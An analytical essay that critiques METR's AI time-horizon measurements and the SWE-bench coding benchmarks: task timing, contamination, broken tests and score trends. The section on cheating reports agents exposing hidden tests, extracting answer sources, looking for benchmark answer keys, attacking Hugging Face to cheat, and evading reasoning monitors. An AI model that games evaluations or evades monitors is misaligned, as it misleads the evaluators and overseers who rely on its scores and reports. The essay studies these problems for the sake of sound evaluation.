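On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to METR, its software had applied a penalty proportional to β², which favoured flatter curves, so the chosen values of *h* and β were not the ones that best fit the data. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise, but this one was strong enough to distort the results.

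A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon for strong models and shortens it for weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of its results lie above 50%, and a flatter curve through them falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so a flatter curve through its results reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon came out too short for nearly all models.

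The correction made the penalty too small to matter. It cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The mistake had lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. This made growth look somewhat faster than it was, so the January doubling times are probably a little too short. The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction. The slope in the worked example was calculated without it, so a corrected curve for Claude Opus 4.5 would be steeper and would imply a 99% horizon longer than 7 seconds.

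### What the number means

A 50% time horizon of two hours means the fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time on tasks from METR's collection that take a skilled newcomer two hours. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both its maintainers and outside contractors who were new to the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and METR could use both solutions as they were. The models' success rates fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore succeed half the time only on jobs that take an experienced employee 10 or 20 minutes.

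The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent can run. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write a program in one go. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The later steps of a long task must depend on the earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault.

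A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that someone can safely hand over any task shorter than two hours. As METR notes, some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are hard to spot.

The 50% figure also averages over large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with about a third of the tasks, provided the user could tell a good result from a bad one.

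## Whether the time horizon measures what it is taken to measure

People use the time horizon to measure both how capable a model is and how fast models are improving. An error can make the first use unreliable without affecting the second. METR's researchers are most confident that horizons on their tasks grow roughly exponentially, less confident in the exact doubling time, less still in any model's exact horizon, and least confident that any of this carries over to real software work. One of them explained this in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critical re-analysis by someone who wrote one of the tasks. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the flaws are too serious for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions from the chart.

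### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR treats a task as hard for an AI if it takes people a long time. But a task can take a long time because it is tedious or because it needs an idea nobody has had, and the number of hours doesn't show which. A reader of the essay *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of a calculator. Multiplying longer numbers takes a person more time, but a calculator gets every product right until the answer has too many digits for it.

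METR's own data contain similar mismatches. METR gave people and models the same issues from its code repository, and three of these took a maintainer five minutes each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one of the three in all five runs. Another required simple comments in ten files, and the models failed it in all of about 30 runs. A January 2026 note on limitations, which one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR, adds a case from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but it doesn't correlate with a model's success rate, and the note's author says he still doesn't know why.

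Human time predicts success much better when averaged over many tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounted for 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. When a reader of *How to game the METR plot* reran the analysis without the tasks of under a minute, the figure fell to 51%. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers this figure, and that METR wrote the short tasks partly to widen the range. That is correct, and the slope of the fitted line hardly changed. Still, human time leaves about half of the variation unexplained among the tasks that matter for current agents, which take minutes to hours. It is therefore a usable measure of difficulty across a large collection of tasks, though it predicts success on any single task poorly.

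Critics also object that no theory predicts an exponential trend. METR presents the trend as an observation, though one of the paper's authors has suggested why it might hold. Large tasks usually break down into several smaller ones, which break down again. If a project consists of four features and each feature of four functions, each step up in complexity multiplies the human time by four. If models move up these levels at a steady pace, their time horizon will grow exponentially, but nobody has explained why the pace should be steady. The trend has held since 2019, but with no theory to explain it, it could end without warning.

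### The people METR timed

Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long humans take to complete the tasks. METR recruited people for HCAST mostly through its staff's professional contacts. About 140 people made 563 attempts, and the original horizon paper had roughly three successful attempts per task, often with the same person supplying times for several tasks. METR also paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so people could earn more by taking longer. Witkin concludes that the times are too long and come from too few people, drawn from one social network, to represent humans in general.

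Paying people by the hour probably distorts their task times less than it might seem to. Suppose someone on $80 an hour drags out a task that takes people four hours on average. Each extra hour earns them $80, but it also puts a bonus at risk. The fastest person on a task got the hourly rate times the average time, which here is $320. With three people competing, a one-in-three chance of that bonus is worth about $107. Working slowly also uses up time that could go to the next paid task. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite temptation, to guess quickly or give up early and move on. Nobody has measured the net effect.

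Unfamiliarity with the work is a bigger problem. In the 50 recordings that METR staff reviewed, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on the same issues, and the January note concedes that top engineers would beat the people METR timed. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR worsened this by choosing tasks that need little background. Most programming needs a lot of background, so forecasts of when AI will automate programming jobs should compare agents with people who know the code.

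This objection succeeds against any single horizon, since METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer. The usual defence is that the trend survives anyway. Kwa and colleagues write that even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend still leads, within a decade, to agents that can do tasks that take people days or weeks. Witkin replies that the error may differ between short and long tasks. He suggests that an expert can't save much time on a very short task but might do a long one in a fraction of the recorded time.

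A made-up case shows why this matters. Model B comes out a year after model A.

| Assumption about human times | Model A's horizon | Model B's horizon | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded times are right | 15 min | 120 min | 8-fold | 4 months |
| Experts are 5 times faster on every task | 3 min | 24 min | 8-fold | 4 months |
| Experts are 2 times faster on the 15-minute tasks and 4 times faster on the 2-hour tasks | 7.5 min | 30 min | 4-fold | 6 months |

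If the recorded times are too long by the same factor for every task, correcting them divides both horizons by that factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves down but keeps its slope. If the error grows with task length, the correction reduces the later model's horizon by a larger factor and flattens the line. If the recorded time is proportional to the expert's time raised to a power γ, the true doubling time is γ times the recorded one. In the last row of the table, γ is 1.5.

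An error that varies with task length changes the slope more over a short stretch of the trend than over a long one. METR argues in its January note that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so such an error wouldn't affect the doubling time much. Suppose the overstatement is four times larger for the longest tasks than for the shortest. A 10,000-fold range is about 13.3 doublings, and a fourfold error removes two of them, which stretches a seven-month doubling time to a little over eight months. But horizons rose from 5 minutes to 320 in the roughly 18 months between the releases of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, which is only six doublings. Removing two of those turns a three-month doubling time into four and a half months. METR's argument therefore holds for the trend since 2019 but is much weaker for the recent acceleration.

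The little evidence on the direction of the error leans against Witkin. On the three repository issues that took maintainers five minutes, contractors were 14 to 19 times slower. On one that took maintainers 20 minutes, they were about 5.5 times slower, though the contractor's fix was not good enough to use. Time spent reading instructions also inflates the recorded times of short tasks most. Long tasks may look shorter than they are, because METR counts only successful attempts and mostly stopped people at eight hours. The task contributor points out that with such a cutoff, a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100 would get about the same recorded time. If these effects dominate, horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

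### Long tasks that nobody timed

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) admits that the lengths of 26 of the 31 longest tasks are estimates. One of these tasks was never completed under METR's test conditions, so the main evidence for its length was the number of hours reported by a tester whom the task's contributor had recruited. METR paid both of them more for a higher number. The contributor says that both reported honestly, but METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

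METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimates of task length made beforehand with human times collected later, for tasks that have both. The comparison suggests that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could actually take a person four.

METR replies that such errors hardly affect the trend. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor, their forecast barely changed. The contributor, who didn't trust the estimates, separately dropped every task with an estimated length from the original data and was surprised to find the trend almost unchanged.

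That result is reassuring about the original paper, but it may not hold for later models. The contributor tentatively suggests that most of the tasks with estimated times were so hard that no model solved them. If every model fails a task, it makes little difference whether its length is 10 hours or 18. By 2026 the best models were passing many of the long tasks, so the length now matters. The missing human times therefore have little effect on the seven-month trend, but they considerably weaken claims about how much growth has sped up since 2025.

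Random errors in recorded task lengths also begin to matter at the top of the range. The tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, just as the highest scorers on an exam include many who were lucky. This probably inflates the measured horizons of models strong enough to pass those tasks.

### Fourteen tasks

During 2025 the best models' horizons lay between about one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had just 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The essay guesses that Anthropic was being careful not to train its models in hacking at the time.

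If so, a company could raise its horizon by training on such contests. METR keeps most of the tasks secret, but the paper that introduced HCAST describes what each one involves. A developer could buy or generate similar problems, and passing one or two more tasks would lift the horizon noticeably. The essay doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. Companies have commercial reasons to train on machine learning and security problems, which happen to be what METR tests.

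METR's January note largely accepts this. Developers train models extensively on problems that a program can grade, so any automatically graded task resembles something they could train on. To avoid overstating the models' abilities at all, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do, which the note describes as hard.

METR's statistician checked one version of this worry by rerunning the analysis with only the private tasks, about 85% of the suite. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from four public RE-Bench problems on which it did far better than Claude Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate rose from 0 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that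 the model had memorized them. RE-Bench's problems involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other problems of that kind.

The comparison can detect training on the tasks themselves. It can't detect training on the same kinds of task, because that would raise scores on private and public tasks alike. Such training would also give the model a real skill, so the scores wouldn't be false. They would just describe the skills that companies are working hardest on, and the trend would overstate progress elsewhere. (Contamination and cheating, which can make a score false, raise separate problems.)

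### Wide intervals and a saturated suite

METR's intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about double it. They are far wider for the strongest models, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

Estimating a 50% horizon requires shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few tasks constrain the curve beyond a 12-hour horizon, and its shape depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. METR's statistician tried a range of reasonable alternative assumptions for Claude Opus 4.6, and nearly all of them lowered the estimate.

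| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same steepness for every model's curve | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

Giving every model's curve the same steepness produced the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit, better than the published method. To correct for errors in the task lengths, the statistician added more random error, measured how the horizon changed, and projected the trend back to zero error. This procedure is shaky, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. The statistician thinks the true reduction for the best models could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, which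 capped task lengths at eight hours, reduced recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

All of these figures fall inside METR's published interval, but the headline estimate of 12 hours is probably too high. Witkin adds that the intervals are too narrow because METR holds the human times fixed when computing them, and he is right that they leave out this source of error. The effect on forecasts is limited, because the difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is a little over one doubling, or about three and a half months of progress at the 89-day doubling rate.

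Saturation undermines the trend more than wide intervals do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. By May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. A lower bound can show that progress hasn't stopped, but it can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, so the suite can't show whether growth has sped up, held steady or slowed for models at that level.

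### Changing the tasks

METR defends the shorter doubling time in version 1.1 by pointing out that its new estimate for the period since 2023, 131 days, lies within the interval it gave for the old one. METR admits that this defence is weaker than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks. METR also had no strict rule for choosing the new tasks.

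Kwa and colleagues found a still faster trend when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite over a similar period, with models from 2024. They think the benchmark's human times explain part of the gap. Its annotators guessed how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, and their guesses were especially low for the easiest fixes. This shortens the weaker models' horizons most. Witkin worries about this kind of length-dependent error, although here it makes growth look faster by shortening the easy tasks.

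Removing tasks can also leave too little data to support a conclusion. The contributor first reported that using only fully private HCAST tasks delayed the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks to 2039. After METR's authors pointed out that this had removed all the very short tasks, the contributor put them back, and the date moved to mid-2030, within about half a year of the forecast from all the tasks. One of METR's authors then fitted the 2024–2025 trend using only the private HCAST tasks and got an 80% interval from early 2026 to mid-2047.

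METR's choice of tasks could also make progress look faster than it would on a random sample of programming work. According to the January note, METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, so models are likely to solve them soon after they appear. METR tries to make tasks equally fair to people and models, but the note acknowledges that some selection bias may remain. The exact doubling time is therefore less reliable than the finding that growth is rapid, particularly over a window of a year or two.

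### Whether the exponential is built in

*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the exponential trend in time horizons might come almost automatically from the method. It recovers much the same trend from each model's overall success rate alone, without regard to which tasks the model passed.

A simplified model shows how this happens. Suppose task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a shortest length *a* to a longest length *b*, and a model passes every task up to length *h* and fails the rest. Its score *s*, the fraction of tasks it passes, is then

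*s* = ln(*h*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), so that *h* = *a* (*b*/*a*)^*s*.

Adding a fixed amount to *s* multiplies *h* by a fixed factor. METR's original tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, a ratio of 108,000, so each extra ten percentage points should multiply the horizon by about 3.2. According to a commenter on the essay, o3 scored 66% overall, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. By the formula, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon should be 1.8 times GPT-5's and 2.8 times o3's. METR's original estimates were 2.1 and 3.1 times.

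The same commenter concluded that a chart of raw scores would show a rise of nine or ten points over about a year of heavy investment, which would please people who think progress is slowing. A METR employee, speaking personally, agreed that the exponential comes from tasks being spread out roughly logarithmically while raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. The S-shaped curve isn't responsible, because a quite different curve also gave an exponential, as did another reader's method that assumed no particular curve.

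Scores could have stalled or jumped, and horizons would have done the same, so the charge that the result is a tautology fails. The logarithmic scale also isn't arbitrary for someone who wants to know when agents will manage a month's work, since that question is about human time. But usefulness doesn't grow at the same rate as the horizon. One of the paper's authors points out that an assistant with twice the horizon needs help half as often, but helping it takes longer each time because it has written more code and failed in more complicated ways. He wouldn't be surprised if doubling the horizon sped up long tasks by only about 1.2 times.

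Raw scores also can't rise past 100%, so the exponential must level off on any fixed set of tasks. To extend it, METR must add longer tasks, and the choice of tasks again affects the slope. It isn't clear which months-long tasks to add. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months involve other people. According to the January note, different reasonable choices could give quite different trends.

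The note's author still stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, and by the straight-line extrapolation that puts month-long tasks at about 2030. He is warier of forecasts in which the trend curves upwards. There is a good argument for some upward curve, because an AI that could do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon. But in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing only the setting that controls the curve can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and existing data provide little evidence about where to set it.

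## Contaminated tasks, broken tests and cheating agents

Even with the right tasks, perfectly timed, METR's scores could mislead if agents passed or failed for the wrong reasons. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether passes and failures reflect what agents can do, both on METR's tasks and on every other benchmark with rising scores.

Contamination raises a score, because a model can remember an answer it could not have worked out. Reward hacking raises it too, unless the evaluators notice. Faulty tests can lower a score by failing correct work over a requirement the instructions never mention, or raise it by checking too little and passing unfinished work.

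A simple formula shows how these errors combine. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the tasks have tests that reject correct work, and that an agent solves a fraction *a* of the sound tasks. It may still pass a fraction *g* of the faulty ones, by remembering the fix, guessing what the test requires, or cheating. Its score is then

score = (1 − *f*)*a* + *fg*.

If a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, an agent that solves 90% of the sound ones scores 72% if it passes none of the faulty ones and 82% if it passes half. Contamination can partly offset the effect of faulty tests, so a benchmark with both problems can still give a score close to the agent's true success rate.

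### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each problem comes from an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers have already resolved the issue, so their code change (the "gold patch") and its tests are public. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change without seeing the tests. To pass, the change must satisfy the tests that the old code failed and must not break any that the old code passed.

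Claude 2, the best model tested in the 2023 SWE-bench paper, solved about 2% of the problems. Some problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that set was 80.9%.

Comparing 2% with 80.9% overstates the improvement a little, because the later models were tested on a cleaner set of problems. But even if every problem Claude 2 solved had been the kind that OpenAI kept, it would have solved only about 7% of those.

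### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. For example, one code change in SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three, but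 the model is given a description of only one.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 struggled with. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. An agent that did perfect work and never guessed a hidden requirement would therefore score about 84%. The best models were already close to that ceiling, which probably explains part of the slowdown.

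Some models also passed problems they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was probably added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, a detail it must have learned from its training data.

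To look for more contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the gold patch and up to 15 turns to draw out details, and a second model checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away. All three questioned models reproduced some details of problems or fixes. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash supplied the bug description and the corrected line of code.

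The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the real fix only deleted those lines, so an agent working on the problem would have had access to them anyway. OpenAI also gives examples instead of a count of contaminated problems, so its audit shows that contamination exists but not how many points it added.

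As a rough estimate, suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 problems (80%), including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. It would then have solved 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%. On these assumptions, the faulty tests lowered its score by more than the suspicious passes raised it. The 88% could still include fixes that the model remembered, because the calculation doesn't check the sound problems for contamination.

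OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, arguing that gains increasingly reflected models' exposure to the problems during training. That is a good reason to ignore the last few points of improvement, but contamination would have to be far more widespread than OpenAI showed to explain the rise from under 7% to about 75%.

### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended that developers instead use SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks built in much the same way. OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. By the time OpenAI audited this benchmark too, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

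In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents, which could run the code and inspect failed attempts, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

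Some of these faults can raise scores, because a model can pass with an incomplete fix when the tests check too little. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

By the engineers' count, the best model also passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% is 587 passes, but they found only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes came from broken ones. Weak tests can account for about 69 of these. If the engineers were right, the model passed at least 36 tasks that had unfair tests or misleading or incomplete instructions, so it must have guessed the hidden requirements or already known the fix.

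### GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also manipulate the scoring. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

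METR normally marks such runs as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the time horizon under two other rules, and the results differed greatly.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first rule assumes that the model could not have done the task without cheating, which may be false. The last rule counts an answer obtained by cheating as finished work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. It may also have removed the tasks the model found hardest, if those were the ones it was most likely to cheat on.

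The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At the 89-day doubling time, changing only the scoring rule shifts the estimate by more than a year of progress. The gap was probably smaller for earlier models. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success, though the outlet labels the article as AI-generated.

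The apparent trend also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. On that reading, OpenAI's June model was no improvement on Anthropic's February model, while the most generous reading shows an enormous increase in time horizons.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Using the trend this way is sensible for assessing risk, but the model then can't also serve as evidence for the trend. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

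### How common cheating is

Rogero (2026) collects other cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a coding benchmark called MirrorCode. In Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times.

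Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably reduce cheating. In a 2025 METR experiment, the rate of cheating was 80% both with the original instructions and with an added request not to cheat. It rose to 95% when the instructions asked the model to use only methods the task's designer would have intended.

Cheating can take considerable skill. In July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Marking those runs as failures is right for measuring whether the agents can do the assigned work, but it doesn't show that they had little ability to carry out long tasks by themselves.

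Like errors in the human times, undetected cheating distorts the trend only if it affects stronger models more or less than weaker ones. The evidence Rogero reviews is mixed. Two studies found that more capable models cheat more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third found that more capable models cheat less. Another study found that models that don't cheat on ordinary tasks may start cheating on harder versions. That would concentrate the errors among the longest tasks, where METR has the least data.

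### Ways of checking

The simplest defence against contamination is to keep tasks secret. METR keeps most of its tasks secret, and removing the public ones barely changed most models' time horizons, though Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Secrecy did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating, because an agent can find a hidden answer in the test environment even if it never saw that answer in training.

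Evaluators can also use tasks created after a model's training data end. A model whose data ended before Django's developers added `edit_only`, for instance, could only have guessed the name. If a model does much worse on these newer tasks than on older ones of similar difficulty, it probably remembered some of the older ones. But the newer tasks may be harder, and each set goes out of date once developers train models on more recent data.

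New tasks also offer little protection if the agent can look up the fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs.

Reading transcripts, the records of everything an agent wrote and did, can catch this kind of behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating. The method works best when models write openly about what they are doing. One study that Rogero cites found an explicit rationale in only 72% of reward-hacking episodes.

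METR worries that later models may learn to hide their cheating, so a falling rate of detected cheating could be a bad sign. OpenAI's tests give this some support. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Zvi expects monitoring a model's reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts.

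### How much of the rise survives

Broken tests alone can't explain the rise on SWE-bench Pro. The first score of 23.3% was about 170 passes. Even if all of those were among the 482 tasks that the engineers thought sound, the model solved at most 35% of the sound tasks. The later score of 80.3% was 587 passes. Even if that included all 249 broken tasks, the model solved at least 338 sound ones, or 70%. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore rose by a factor of about two or more in eight months, before allowing for contamination and cheating.

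Discounting retrieved fixes could remove much more of the rise. If 63% of the best model's passes were retrieved and counted as failures, its score would drop from 80.3% to about 30%, not far above where scores on the benchmark started. That adjustment is too harsh, because an agent that looks up a fix might have been able to write one, and earlier models may have looked up fixes too. Cursor's figure also comes from one model's runs, judged by another model. Still, the rise on SWE-bench Pro is weak evidence of growing skill unless evaluators block access to the fixes and run the models again. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, likewise concludes that weak tests or leaked training data account for a substantial share of reported SWE-bench successes.

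METR's results hold up better because most of its tasks are private and it marks detected cheating as failure. Even the lowest re-analysis estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which used only private tasks, was eight times the time horizon of o1, released fourteen months earlier. It is hard to explain a rise that large by memorized answers or by cheating that several reviewers missed, although neither using private tasks nor failing detected cheating can rule out training on similar tasks.

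The evidence is weaker for models released since the middle of 2026. METR's November update still found exponential improvement on work that a program can check, according to Newsroom America. But the GPT-5.6 Sol result shows that when a model cheats this often, its long-task score depends mostly on how many of the cheating runs evaluators catch. Even without cheating, a pass shows only that the code satisfied the tests, and METR found in 2025 that code that did so very rarely passed a manual review.

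## Reliability and dependence on scaffolds

Premise 4 requires agents to succeed reliably, but METR's headline time horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. Part of his answer was that real work often needs a success rate of 95% or more, and time horizons at that rate are much shorter.

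Ho admits that he doesn't know what the right success rate is. He also grants that people fail more often on longer tasks, but he thinks the failures of METR's human testers, many of whom lacked the expertise or gave up early, are of little use in deciding how to judge an AI.

### When half is enough

The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends mostly on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose someone hands an agent a task that would take them a time *T*, spends a time *k* checking the result, and does the task themselves if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, they spend on average

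*k* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

which is less than *T* whenever *k* is less than *pT*. At 50%, it is worth handing over a two-hour task if checking takes less than an hour. With a ten-minute check, the average falls from 120 minutes to 70. With a 90-minute check, it rises to 150.

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure and that failures do no harm. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. It also points out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. A 50% success rate can be useful for drafts, which a user can throw away, but not for actions that can't be undone.

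On tasks near its horizon, retrying could raise GPT-5's success rate to at most about 67%, however many attempts it got. It always passed about a third of these tasks, and retrying could help on only about another third. If attempts were independent, three tries with a 50% chance of success each would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

### Chains of steps

Long tasks seem to require near-perfect accuracy at each step. If every step must be right and the agent never fixes a mistake, an agent that is 99% accurate per step has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task. A 95% chance would require 99.95% accuracy per step.

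Repairing mistakes changes this a great deal. Suppose the agent still makes mistakes on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes some of them before they do lasting damage. If we ignore the extra steps that repairs take, its chance of success is as follows.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
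| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that fixes nine in ten of its mistakes can complete tasks ten times as long, with the same chance of success, as an agent that makes mistakes equally often but fixes none.

Agents can repair their mistakes, at least on some tasks. On two benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, which involve scientific programming and reproducing published results, almost every run contained at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their own results were 13 to 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and mistakes may be easier to fix on easier tasks.

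METR's curves can't show how errors build up within a run. If mistakes accumulated at a constant rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon would succeed a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. The original curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 40% success rate on those longer tasks. But that curve pools tasks the agent always passes with tasks it always fails, which flattens the curve however errors build up.

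### Studies that vary the length

A cleaner test is to lengthen the same kind of task and measure how the success rate changes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* for web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks, and plotted success against length for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success held fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply, almost at once for web and robot tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks.

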